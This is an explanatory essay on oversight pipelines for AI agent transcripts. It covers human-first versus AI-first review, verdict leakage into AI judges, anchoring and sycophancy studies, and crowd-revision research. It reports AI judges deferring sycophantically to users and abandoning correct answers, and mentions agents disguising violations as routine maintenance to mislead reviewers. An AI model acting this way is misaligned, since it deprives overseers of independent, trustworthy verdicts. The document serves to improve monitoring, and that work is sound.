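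Judging first can fail to improve accuracy even when the AI's advice is bad. In November 2026, Schlicker and colleagues published a trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, and that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, also reports that judging first did not improve overall accuracy.

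The last block was unusual because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. If the mismatch misled the physicians' first judgments, committing to those judgments would have made them less likely to correct wrong answers. The gap also comes from one block of a small trial, so chance may account for some of it. Still, the result is evidence against relying on human-first ordering as a safeguard when an AI breaks down. According to Neely, even when the researchers asked directly, only 37.5% of the physicians said the system had got worse.

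Older studies had already found that people who commit to a judgment first use AI advice less. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional verdict on each finding. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who judged first reported it 65% of the time. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional verdicts, and kept their original verdict in about 95% of their disagreements with the AI.

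Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the human-first group, but accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. The AI-first group missed 16% of the findings that were present and had a false-alarm rate of 8%, compared with 17% and 9% for the human-first group. These differences are too small to favour either order.

Cabitza and colleagues found a significant advantage for AI-first in two studies. In one, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The less experienced readers were 83% accurate with AI-first and 63% with human-first, and the experts were 82% and 68% accurate. Simply copying the AI would have given only 70% accuracy, so copying cannot explain the AI-first results. To reach 83%, readers had to find the correct diagnosis in at least 43%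 of the cases where the AI was wrong.

The researchers suggest that physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis defended it, while those who started with the AI's answer examined it as they might their own first hunch. The AI's advice was correct in all of the first five cases, which may also have rewarded physicians who trusted it early.

In the other study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Radiologists were again more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, but the difference came from cases where the AI added a heat map showing which parts of the scan had influenced it. With heat maps, the less specialised radiologists were 73% accurate when they judged first and 83% when they saw the AI first, and the more specialised were 80% and 86% accurate. Without heat maps, the less specialised were 84% and 81% accurate,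 and the more specialised were 85% accurate in either order. Showing an explanation after the person has committed to a judgment may therefore do more harm than the order itself, though 12 radiologists are too few to be sure.

### When judging first pays

Reviewers who reach a verdict before seeing the AI's advice can more easily notice when the two conflict, but they also have a position to defend. Which effect matters more depends on the size of each and on how often the AI is wrong.

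Let w be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. In those cases, suppose that final verdicts are more accurate under human-first than under AI-first by g percentage points. In the remaining cases, suppose that they are less accurate by l points. The average change in accuracy from choosing human-first is:

> wg − (1 − w)l

This is positive when w(g + l) is greater than l, so human-first pays when:

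> w > l / (g + l)

If judging first raises accuracy by 15 points when the AI's advice is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the advice is right, it breaks even when the AI is wrong in one case out of six. Judging first would lower average accuracy by 1.2 points with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and raise it by 2.4 points with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time.

Two of the experiments report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The figures from Fogliato and colleagues cover only the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least.

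| Source of the figures | Gain when advice is wrong (g) | Loss when advice is right (l) | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 15 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Yan | 16.2 | 1.0 | 5.8% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 33.3% |

These break-even shares are rough. If the true loss in Yan's trial were 12 points, near the largest loss consistent with the data, the break-even share would be 43% instead of 5.8%. Fogliato and colleagues found differences that are small compared with their margins of error. But their AI was wrong on only about 6% of findings, which is consistent with the slight advantage they observed when people saw the AI first.

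The electrocardiogram study is harder to reconcile with a small l, the accuracy lost by judging first when the advice is right. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases, yet AI-first was 14 to 20 points more accurate. Even if judging first had made no difference when the advice was wrong, it would have had to lower accuracy by at least 20 points when the advice was right. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, g, the accuracy gained by judging first when the advice is wrong, was −13 points. If judging first lowers accuracy whether the advice is right or wrong, no break-even share exists. A designer should therefore measure g and l on the pipeline's own cases.

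The gain also depends on what the person can see that the AI cannot. Judging first helps the person avoid the AI's errors only if their first verdict is right, so g will be small when the person also errs on the cases the AI gets wrong, as both groups of physicians did in the study of rare orthopaedic diseases.

Average accuracy can also hide whether violations are caught. Suppose the team in the running example reads all 10,000 transcripts, and the gain of 15 points and the loss of 3 apply equally to flagged and cleared transcripts. The table shows how human-first would change the results compared with AI-first.

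| AI's verdict | Transcripts | Effect of judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Violation missed | 20 | 3 more violations caught |
| Violation flagged | 180 | about 5 more violations missed |
| Clean transcript flagged | 490 | about 74 fewer false alarms |
| Clean transcript cleared | 9,310 | about 279 more false alarms |

The company would catch more of the AI's misses but miss more violations in total, because some reviewers would stick with a mistaken "no violation" after the AI had correctly flagged the transcript. If reviewers seldom dismissed a correct flag, so that the loss on flagged violations was 1 point instead of 3, judging first would catch 3 violations the AI missed and lose about 2 it had flagged. The company therefore needs to know how its reviewers treat transcripts the AI flagged and, separately, how they treat those it cleared. It also has to decide how many false alarms it would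 accept to catch one more violation.

A company can use human-first for part of its queue even if AI-first is more accurate on average. Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first when an AI is first introduced and at regular intervals after that, despite their own results. The unaided first verdicts show whether people are losing their skills and whether the AI is still improving their decisions. They would also let the company estimate how correlated human and AI errors are, if it can establish the right answers.

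### Time and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's doesn't always take longer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the two groups of radiologists spent an average of 189 and 191 seconds on each image. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers removed six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

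In the running example, the AI flags 670 transcripts a week. An extra 57 seconds on each would add 10.6 hours of work a week, and an extra 92 seconds would add 17.1 hours. Keeping the AI's verdict secret could add far more work, because the queue would also have to include transcripts that the AI had cleared. Adding 670 of these, at 688 seconds each, would take another 128 hours a week.

Showing the AI's answer first has a less visible drawback, because people who have an answer in front of them seldom admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and always let participants decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without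 AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

People with access to the AI were also surer of themselves and more often wrong. In one experiment without financial incentives, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying participants for right answers and fining them for wrong ones helped only a little. Under these incentives, participants declined to answer 7% of the time when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would in an AI-first pipeline, compared with 39% of the time without AI.

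Since the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, the loss of accuracy does not generalize to a reliable AI. They also did not test whether people who answer before seeing the advice are more willing to admit ignorance. But if a reviewer records "cannot tell" before seeing the AI's verdict, the record of that doubt remains after any change of mind. The company could send such a transcript to a second person even if the first reviewer later accepts the AI's "no violation".

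However, judging first may make people less likely to ask for help later. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion if they had already committed to a diagnosis. A human-first pipeline should therefore refer important disagreements to a second person automatically.

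## Keeping the human verdict from the AI

Having the person judge first keeps the AI from influencing the person's verdict, but an AI that receives that verdict may copy it. This happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where complete overlap with the physician's diagnoses was 48% when the AI received them and 3% when it did not.

Copying gives the person more influence than the designer intended. Suppose a pipeline averages two severity scores, h from the person and a from the AI, and that an AI that receives h moves a share k of the way towards it. The average becomes:

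> ½h + ½((1 − k)a + kh) = ((1 + k)/2)h + ((1 − k)/2)a

If the person's score is 40, the AI's blind score would have been 70, and k is 0.4, the AI reports 58. The average is then 49 instead of 55, which gives the person's score 70% of the weight. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 30 points to 18, so a rule that sends cases with gaps of more than 20 points to a second reviewer would miss this one.

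### How the verdict reaches the AI

The simplest way to leak the human verdict to the AI is to include the reviewer's notes in the prompt. A leading question, such as "Can you confirm that this transcript is clean?", also reveals what the reviewer thinks.

A human verdict can also reach the AI through conversation history, especially if a reviewer discusses cases with the same AI that later judges them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) analysed 300 conversations between 13 models and simulated users. In the direct version of the test, the share of model verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% over a conversation.

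Metadata can reveal a verdict even if nobody mentions it. The AI can infer from an earlier score, a "revised version" label or an attempt number that somebody has already judged the case, and often how. An AI with access to a company's ticket system could also find the verdict by searching. Forecasting researchers have a similar problem with betting prices, which summarise what other people think. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) removed search results that showed the question's market price, because a model could copy it.

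Past verdicts can also influence the AI when they serve as examples in its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small Llama model four examples of how to mark answers to questions about videos. When two or three of the examples were rejections, the model accepted about as many answers as human markers did. When three were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, where the human markers accepted 57%, and 83% on another, where they accepted 64%.

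Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But its direction is a concern for oversight, because where 98% of transcripts are clean, as in the running example, nearly all examples drawn at random from past cases would be labelled "no violation".

It is hardest to keep the reviewers' judgments from influencing the AI when it is trained on their labels, because removing metadata won't help. The company needs some training labels from people who don't review cases in the pipeline.

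### What an earlier score does to an AI judge

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of leaked metadata. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five answers each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

Each model scored every answer under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task, the answer and the marking guide. The second added a note that the answer was a revision. The third added the note, an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers chose the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a failing score and contained no information about the answer, although the prompt presented it as genuine. Of 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score.

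The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

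The average score fell by a statistically significant amount for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Relative to the spread of a model's scores (Cohen's d), the fall ranged from 0.02 to 0.71. Code review scores fell least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other tasks. That is mildly encouraging for agent monitoring, because agent transcripts are often mostly code and commands.

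It is less clear whether a lower prior score does more damage. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, which the researchers call a threshold-like response. On a summarisation answer, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27 points, so the value of the prior score can matter.

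The researchers tried two remedies on the summarisation answer. Without either, the metadata lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points. When they asked the model to reason step by step, the score fell by 0.63 points. When they told it to disregard prior scores and revision metadata, the score still fell by 0.46 points, but the size of the prior score no longer made a difference.

A second experiment used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older classifier had labelled each case, and people had established the correct labels. On the 222 cases that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time when judging blind and 23.0% with a revision note, but only 11.3% when the metadata included the classifier's wrong label.

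When the researchers put a wrong label in the metadata of the 219 cases the classifier got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning prevented this drop, keeping accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label. It worked less well on the cases the classifier got wrong, where the wrong label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. With step-by-step reasoning, they fell from 36.9% to 22.5%. Leaving the earlier verdict out is therefore safer than telling the AI to ignore it.

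In the running example, if human and AI errors are independent, the AI catches 36 of the 40 violations that the person misses. If seeing the person's "no violation" verdict cut the AI's corrections by 48%, as the wrong label did for GPT-4.1, the AI would catch about 19.

That calculation is only illustrative. The experiments didn't attribute the earlier verdicts to a person. The main experiment used only failing scores, so it cannot show how far a mistaken pass would raise an AI's score. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the prior score may not account for the whole effect. Newer models may also respond differently.

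### When a person states a view

More recent models still defer to users, some much more than others. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models whether the narrator of a short moral story had acted wrongly. They then showed each model its earlier answer followed by a line from the user, and asked for a verdict again. A control left out the user's line, so the researchers could subtract the changes in verdict that would have happened without it.

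Some lines stated the opposite verdict, and others only questioned the model's answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
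| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model may therefore resist one kind of pressure but yield to the other, and a single sycophancy score can hide this difference. Neither kind swayed Claude Opus 5, even on stories where its own answers varied.

For the other models, a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points greater on stories where a model's own answers were divided than on stories where it always gave the same answer. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5 was most divided, a contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 92 points. A leaked human verdict may therefore do the most harm on ambiguous cases, where an independent second opinion would be especially useful.

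The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so these figures measure influence, not error. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

The form of the question also matters. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure from the user pushed them towards "no". If this happened in an oversight pipeline, "Is there a violation?" would produce more clearances and "Is this transcript clean?" would produce more flags. Asking both questions in separate sessions would reveal the problem.

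Sycophancy does not seem to be disappearing on its own. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which a chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for the choice they were leaning towards than against it. The researchers also sent opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

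Direct instructions can make a model less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement with false claims. Responses averaged 2.21 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average to 1.16, while a longer instruction that made the model reason through several steps reduced it to 1.42. A Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included Keough and three family members, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The result supports adding a short instruction as a second safeguard, but the study did not test verdicts hidden in metadata.

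### When the AI discounts the person

A leaked verdict can also have too little influence. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had a GPT-4 agent combine two predictions over 200 rounds in each condition. The agent received each predictor's latest error and sometimes a label identifying the predictor as a human or a machine-learning model. The researchers calculated each prediction's weight, out of 100, from how close the agent's final answer was to it.

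When both predictors made similarly large errors, a prediction labelled "human" received 1.5 points less weight than an unlabelled one, while the machine label made no significant difference. When one predictor was less accurate, the penalty for the human was 1.6 points (standard error 0.8) in the first position and 2.5 points (standard error 1.0) in the second. These effects are small, and the standard errors are too large to show that coming second increased the penalty.

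Feng and colleagues also conclude that the agent penalised human errors more severely than machine errors. Their regression only weakly supports this, because the extra penalty for each unit of error was about the same under both labels. The trust the agent reported was a poor guide to its behaviour. When human and unlabelled predictors made similarly large errors, it reported no significant difference in trust between them but gave the human less weight.

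Other AI judges favour answers attributed to people. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. On one set of explanations, swapping the "human" and "unknown" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 7% in favour of the answer labelled human. A designer therefore cannot correct for a leaked human verdict by assuming that the AI will always overweight it or always underweight it.

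### When the human verdict would help

Withholding a reviewer's input from the AI can also withhold evidence. For example, the reviewer may have phoned an engineer and learned that a suspicious deletion was authorised. The AI needs that fact to judge correctly, but not the reviewer's conclusion that the transcript is clean, so the pipeline can add only the fact to the case file.

Even a verdict given without reasons contains information if the person has some skill. Forecasting provides the clearest evidence, because researchers can compare forecasts made with and without other people's views. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

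In an early experiment, reported in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for probabilities on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. They then gave the models the human crowd's median forecast and invited them to revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15.

Yet averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better still, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, so the models had used the human forecast less effectively than averaging did. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest because both models are long out of date. A tournament crowd is also likely to be more reliable than one reviewer.

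Newer systems also perform better when given human judgments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 76 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. With web search, the system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it (lower is better), while the price alone scored 0.096. Without search, adding the price improved the model's score from 0.116 to 0.103, which was still worse than the price alone.

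Combining AI and crowd forecasts by formula can improve accuracy even when the AI is less accurate than the crowd. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, the AI scored 0.126 and the market's crowd forecast scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106.

A forecast made with the crowd's view in hand may add little to that view. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that an AI agent's forecasts improved substantially when its prompt included the market price. But on 200 market questions, that agent was not significantly more accurate than the price alone. Hiding the price does not guarantee a useful forecast either, since every model that Tao and colleagues tested without the price was less accurate than the market.

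Whether to show the AI the human verdict depends on what the AI's answer is for. Showing it may help if a company wants the best single forecast. But a company that wants to know whether the AI's evidence supports the person's verdict needs the AI to answer before seeing that verdict. According to *Programming Prescience* (2026), one forecasting platform removed bots' access to the human community's prediction, partly so that their forecasts would reflect situations in which no consensus was available. Several people who built bots had been using that prediction as a starting point.

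### A two-pass procedure

A pipeline can get both a blind verdict and a response to the person's reasoning by running the AI twice.

> Pipeline freezes the case file → AI judges it in several fresh sessions → pipeline stores the AI's verdict → pipeline gives the AI the person's verdict and reasons → AI critiques the reasoning

The pipeline should copy the case file before the human reviewer opens the case. The copy contains the transcript, the rules and any factual background, but no comments, status fields, earlier scores or revision labels. Filtering the file later is riskier. When Tao and colleagues repeated their web searches after the outcomes were known, the results nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of questions, despite filters meant to exclude later pages.

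Each AI judgment needs a fresh session with no memory of earlier cases and no access to tickets or reviewers' notes. The question in the prompt should be neutral, and any examples should include a balanced mix of verdicts.

The company should also keep the model version fixed, because an automatic update can change how the AI behaves. In Keough's tests without special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 models. The company needs to repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

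Taking several samples makes the result depend less on chance. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten forecasts improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114, and most of the benefit came from the first five. The samples must come from separate sessions, because a model that can see its previous answer tends to repeat it. Huang and Zhang tested this on stories where a model's own answers varied, by placing a bare verdict in the conversation. The model switched from that verdict only about half as often as fresh answers would have differed from it. Repeated samples cannot remove the model's consistent mistakes, but the company can recognize an ambiguous case from a split such as three to two.

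The pipeline stores every sample and the combined verdict, with the time and the exact input, before it releases the human verdict to the AI. The second pass cannot overwrite this record.

In the second pass, the AI receives the person's verdict and reasons, without the person's name or rank. It doesn't vote again, but looks for evidence that the person overlooked or misread, and cites the relevant transcript lines so that someone can check each objection. Because the AI may still be sycophantic, the prompt should ask for the strongest evidence against the person's verdict, even if the AI's blind verdict was the same, and allow the answer "none found". If the person's reasons include a new fact, such as the engineer's authorisation, the pipeline can add it to the frozen file and run the blind pass again in fresh sessions, keeping both results.

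## Revealing the answers and allowing revision

Once the person and the AI have each recorded a blind verdict, the pipeline can show each judge the other's answer and let both revise. This can help a judge catch something they missed, as when the AI cites a command that the reviewer scrolled past. It can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer. Most research on revision concerns groups of people.

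### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects expert judgments in rounds without letting the experts meet. Dalkey and Helmer, of the American research institute RAND, proposed it in 1963. Its purpose was to avoid the failings of committees, whose members may conform, leave the work to others or dwell on what everyone already knows. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, describe the steps:

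> Experts record judgments privately → moderator circulates the judgments and reasons without names → experts revise privately → moderator repeats the exchange until the panel agrees

Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and repeated rounds let the experts change their minds. The moderator controls what they learn from each other and usually reports the mean or median of their answers.

What reviewers can learn from each other depends on what the moderator circulates. Suppose five reviewers give a transcript severity scores of 20, 30, 35, 40 and 90, and the reviewer who gave 90 noticed that the agent had copied a password. If the moderator passes on this reason, the other four can check the line and raise their scores. If they receive only the median, 35, they learn nothing about the password, and the reviewer who noticed it has a reason to doubt the score of 90.

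Experiments support circulating both statistics and reasons. According to Gürçay and colleagues, Best found in 1974 that a panel was more accurate with both than with statistics alone. Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that either kind of feedback was better than none.

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, as Gürçay and colleagues report it, found that Delphi panels usually outperformed averages of independent judgments. The panels also outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two. These counts don't show how large the benefit was, and some of the comparisons may have favoured Delphi. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that in one early experiment the groups answered several times while the people working alone answered once. Some of the groups' advantage may therefore have come from thinking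 again.

Other protocols, such as IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), let people talk between two private estimates, a sequence known as "estimate-talk-estimate". Gürçay and colleagues tested the sequence on 16 factual questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, they answered privately, discussed the question for 90 seconds in online chat groups of 8 to 10, and answered privately again. The chat page showed everyone's first estimate and confidence.

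Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those who talked improved on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for the group's. In one discussion condition, the median error for the height of the tallest building fell from 2,093 feet to 948. Estimates also moved closer together on more than 80% of the questions.

Most of the benefit may come from the first revision. In an experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median error on a 100-point scale was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, so the first revision produced about 90% of the total improvement. A pipeline that keeps going until its judges agree could spend most of its time on rounds that add little accuracy.

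### Agreement without accuracy

Estimates can converge without the group's answer improving. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, and each student answered six questions about geography and crime, giving five estimates per question. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid for accurate estimates in every round, so nobody gained by conforming.

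A few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. For example, Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the average of the first estimates was 838. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence. For the murder question, it was 174.

Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of students' estimates within groups but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth further from the middle of those estimates, while the students grew more confident. The problem was less severe on easier questions.

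Lorenz and colleagues explain the result with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

> squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right severity score is 60, the person gives 40 and the AI gives 70. Their average is 55, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250, and the variance of the two scores is 225. If the two judges see each other's scores and move to 53 and 57, the average is still 55 and its squared error is still 25. The average individual squared error drops to 29 and the variance to 4. Both judges are closer to the right score, but their average is no better, and the right score no longer lies between theirs.

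The published dispute over the experiment was about this distinction. Farrell reanalysed the data and pointed out that sharing estimates had made individuals more accurate. In *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011), the original researchers agreed, but answered that individual error has to fall when the spread narrows and the group's error stays the same. They were concerned about an outsider who sees the final estimates and assumes that the truth lies somewhere among them. A manager who sees scores of 53 and 57, without the original 40 and 70, could make the same mistake.

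The distinction also changes how to read the benefits of discussion. The improvements Gürçay and colleagues measured were in individual estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same data and found that the group's average had moved closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Who influences whom

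Other experiments did find that sharing estimates improved the group's average. Becker's thesis includes one, published in 2017, with 1,360 people recruited online. They estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their estimates twice. In 13 "decentralised" networks of 40 people, everybody had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates. In 13 "centralised" networks, also of 40, one randomly chosen person had many more contacts than the others. Another eight groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

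In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's average fell by 10%, individual errors by 23% and the spread by 43%. In the groups without social information, the average did not improve significantly. Becker argues that the study by Lorenz and colleagues was too small to detect such an improvement.

The average improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, even after Becker allowed for how far they had been from their contacts' average. Everyone else moved towards them, which pulled the average towards the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using such differences in how much people revise to improve a group's estimates.

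In the centralised networks, the group's estimates instead moved toward the central person's. This improved the group's average if that person's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, and worsened it otherwise. The gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's average correlated at 0.92 with the change in the average. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

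However, giving everyone equal exposure does not guarantee an improvement. Becker and colleagues later assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half the groups exchanged only numbers, and the other half talked in a chat room for three minutes. The average became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers and 54% of those that talked, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

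Whether discussion improved a group's average depended on where most first estimates fell. It improved the average in 69% of groups when most estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, and in 40% when most were on the other side. For instance, estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 70 have an average of 25, so most of the group is on the same side as the truth if the truth is 15, but on the other side if it is 30. Which side the majority was on made little difference to groups that exchanged only numbers.

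Becker and colleagues suggest this happens because a chat lets one person dominate, which makes the group resemble a centralised network. Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group average as the true answer. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so the person who dominated was in effect a random member, and therefore more likely to come from the majority.

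A dominant voice can even help when some of the other estimates are extreme. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence gave better results than equal influence when the first estimates included a long tail of extreme values, and worse results when they did not. A randomly chosen person is unlikely to be one of the few with an extreme estimate, whereas a plain average includes all of them. This matters more for a pipeline that estimates financial losses than for one that gives scores from 0 to 100. In either case, taking the median would limit the effect of outliers without giving anyone extra influence.

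Confidence helps a group only if the confident people tend to be right. In a Delphi-style experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. An agent that disguises a violation as routine maintenance is deliberately creating a tricky question for its reviewers. Most of the learning in the experiment was among people who had admitted they were undecided, which is another reason to include "cannot tell" on the form for the first verdict.

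Reviewers who answer in sequence can also copy each other's mistakes. Suppose nine reviewers, each independently right 80% of the time, give verdicts one after another and can see all the earlier ones. Each reasonably joins any side that is at least two verdicts ahead, and otherwise follows their own judgment. If the first two reviewers are wrong, the other seven will copy them. The majority ends up wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 2% if all nine judge without seeing the others' verdicts. Economists call this an information cascade. Comments on a shared ticket can produce one even if nobody intended it.

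### One AI that every reviewer sees

An AI whose answer goes to every reviewer resembles the central person in Becker's experiment. Suppose n reviewers score a transcript, see the AI's score and each move a share k of the way towards it. If h is the average of their first scores and a is the AI's score, the average of their revised scores is:

> (1 − k)h + ka

The AI's share of the influence is k, however many reviewers take part. If their errors are unbiased and unrelated to each other and to the AI's, the variance of the revised average is:

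> (1 − k)²s²/n + k²t²

Here, s is a reviewer's typical error and t is the AI's. Adding reviewers shrinks only the first term. The table shows the typical errors for five reviewers who are each off by 10 points before they see the AI's score.

| Share of the way moved towards the AI (k) | One reviewer, AI typically off by 10 | Average of five, AI typically off by 10 | Average of five, AI typically off by 5 |
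|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

If the AI is only as accurate as one reviewer, moving halfway towards its score makes each reviewer more accurate but the panel's average less accurate. A company that tracked only individual accuracy would conclude that showing the AI's score had helped. Even with a hundred reviewers, the typical error of the panel's average would not fall below 5 points. A plain average of the five blind scores and the AI's score would have a typical error of 4.1 points.

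If the AI is twice as accurate as a reviewer, moving halfway toward its answer is close to ideal. The company can measure the AI's accuracy beforehand, which Becker's groups could not do with their central person. But the AI is central in every case, so any blind spot affects the whole queue, while a randomly chosen person's blind spot affects one group.

Revision by a single person and a single AI raises a different problem. Suppose the person moves 30% of the way towards the AI's latest score in each round and the AI moves 40% of the way towards the person's. Starting from 40 and 70, they reach 49 and 58 after one round, then 51.7 and 54.4, and eventually settle at about 52.9. If k is the share that the person moves and m is the share that the AI moves, the final score is:

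> (m × person's first score + k × AI's first score) / (k + m)

The judge who revises their answer less therefore has more influence on the result. In Becker's decentralised networks this helped, because the people who revised less tended to be more accurate. There is no reason to expect the same between a person and an AI, because a sycophantic AI would revise toward the person's answer even when its own was right.

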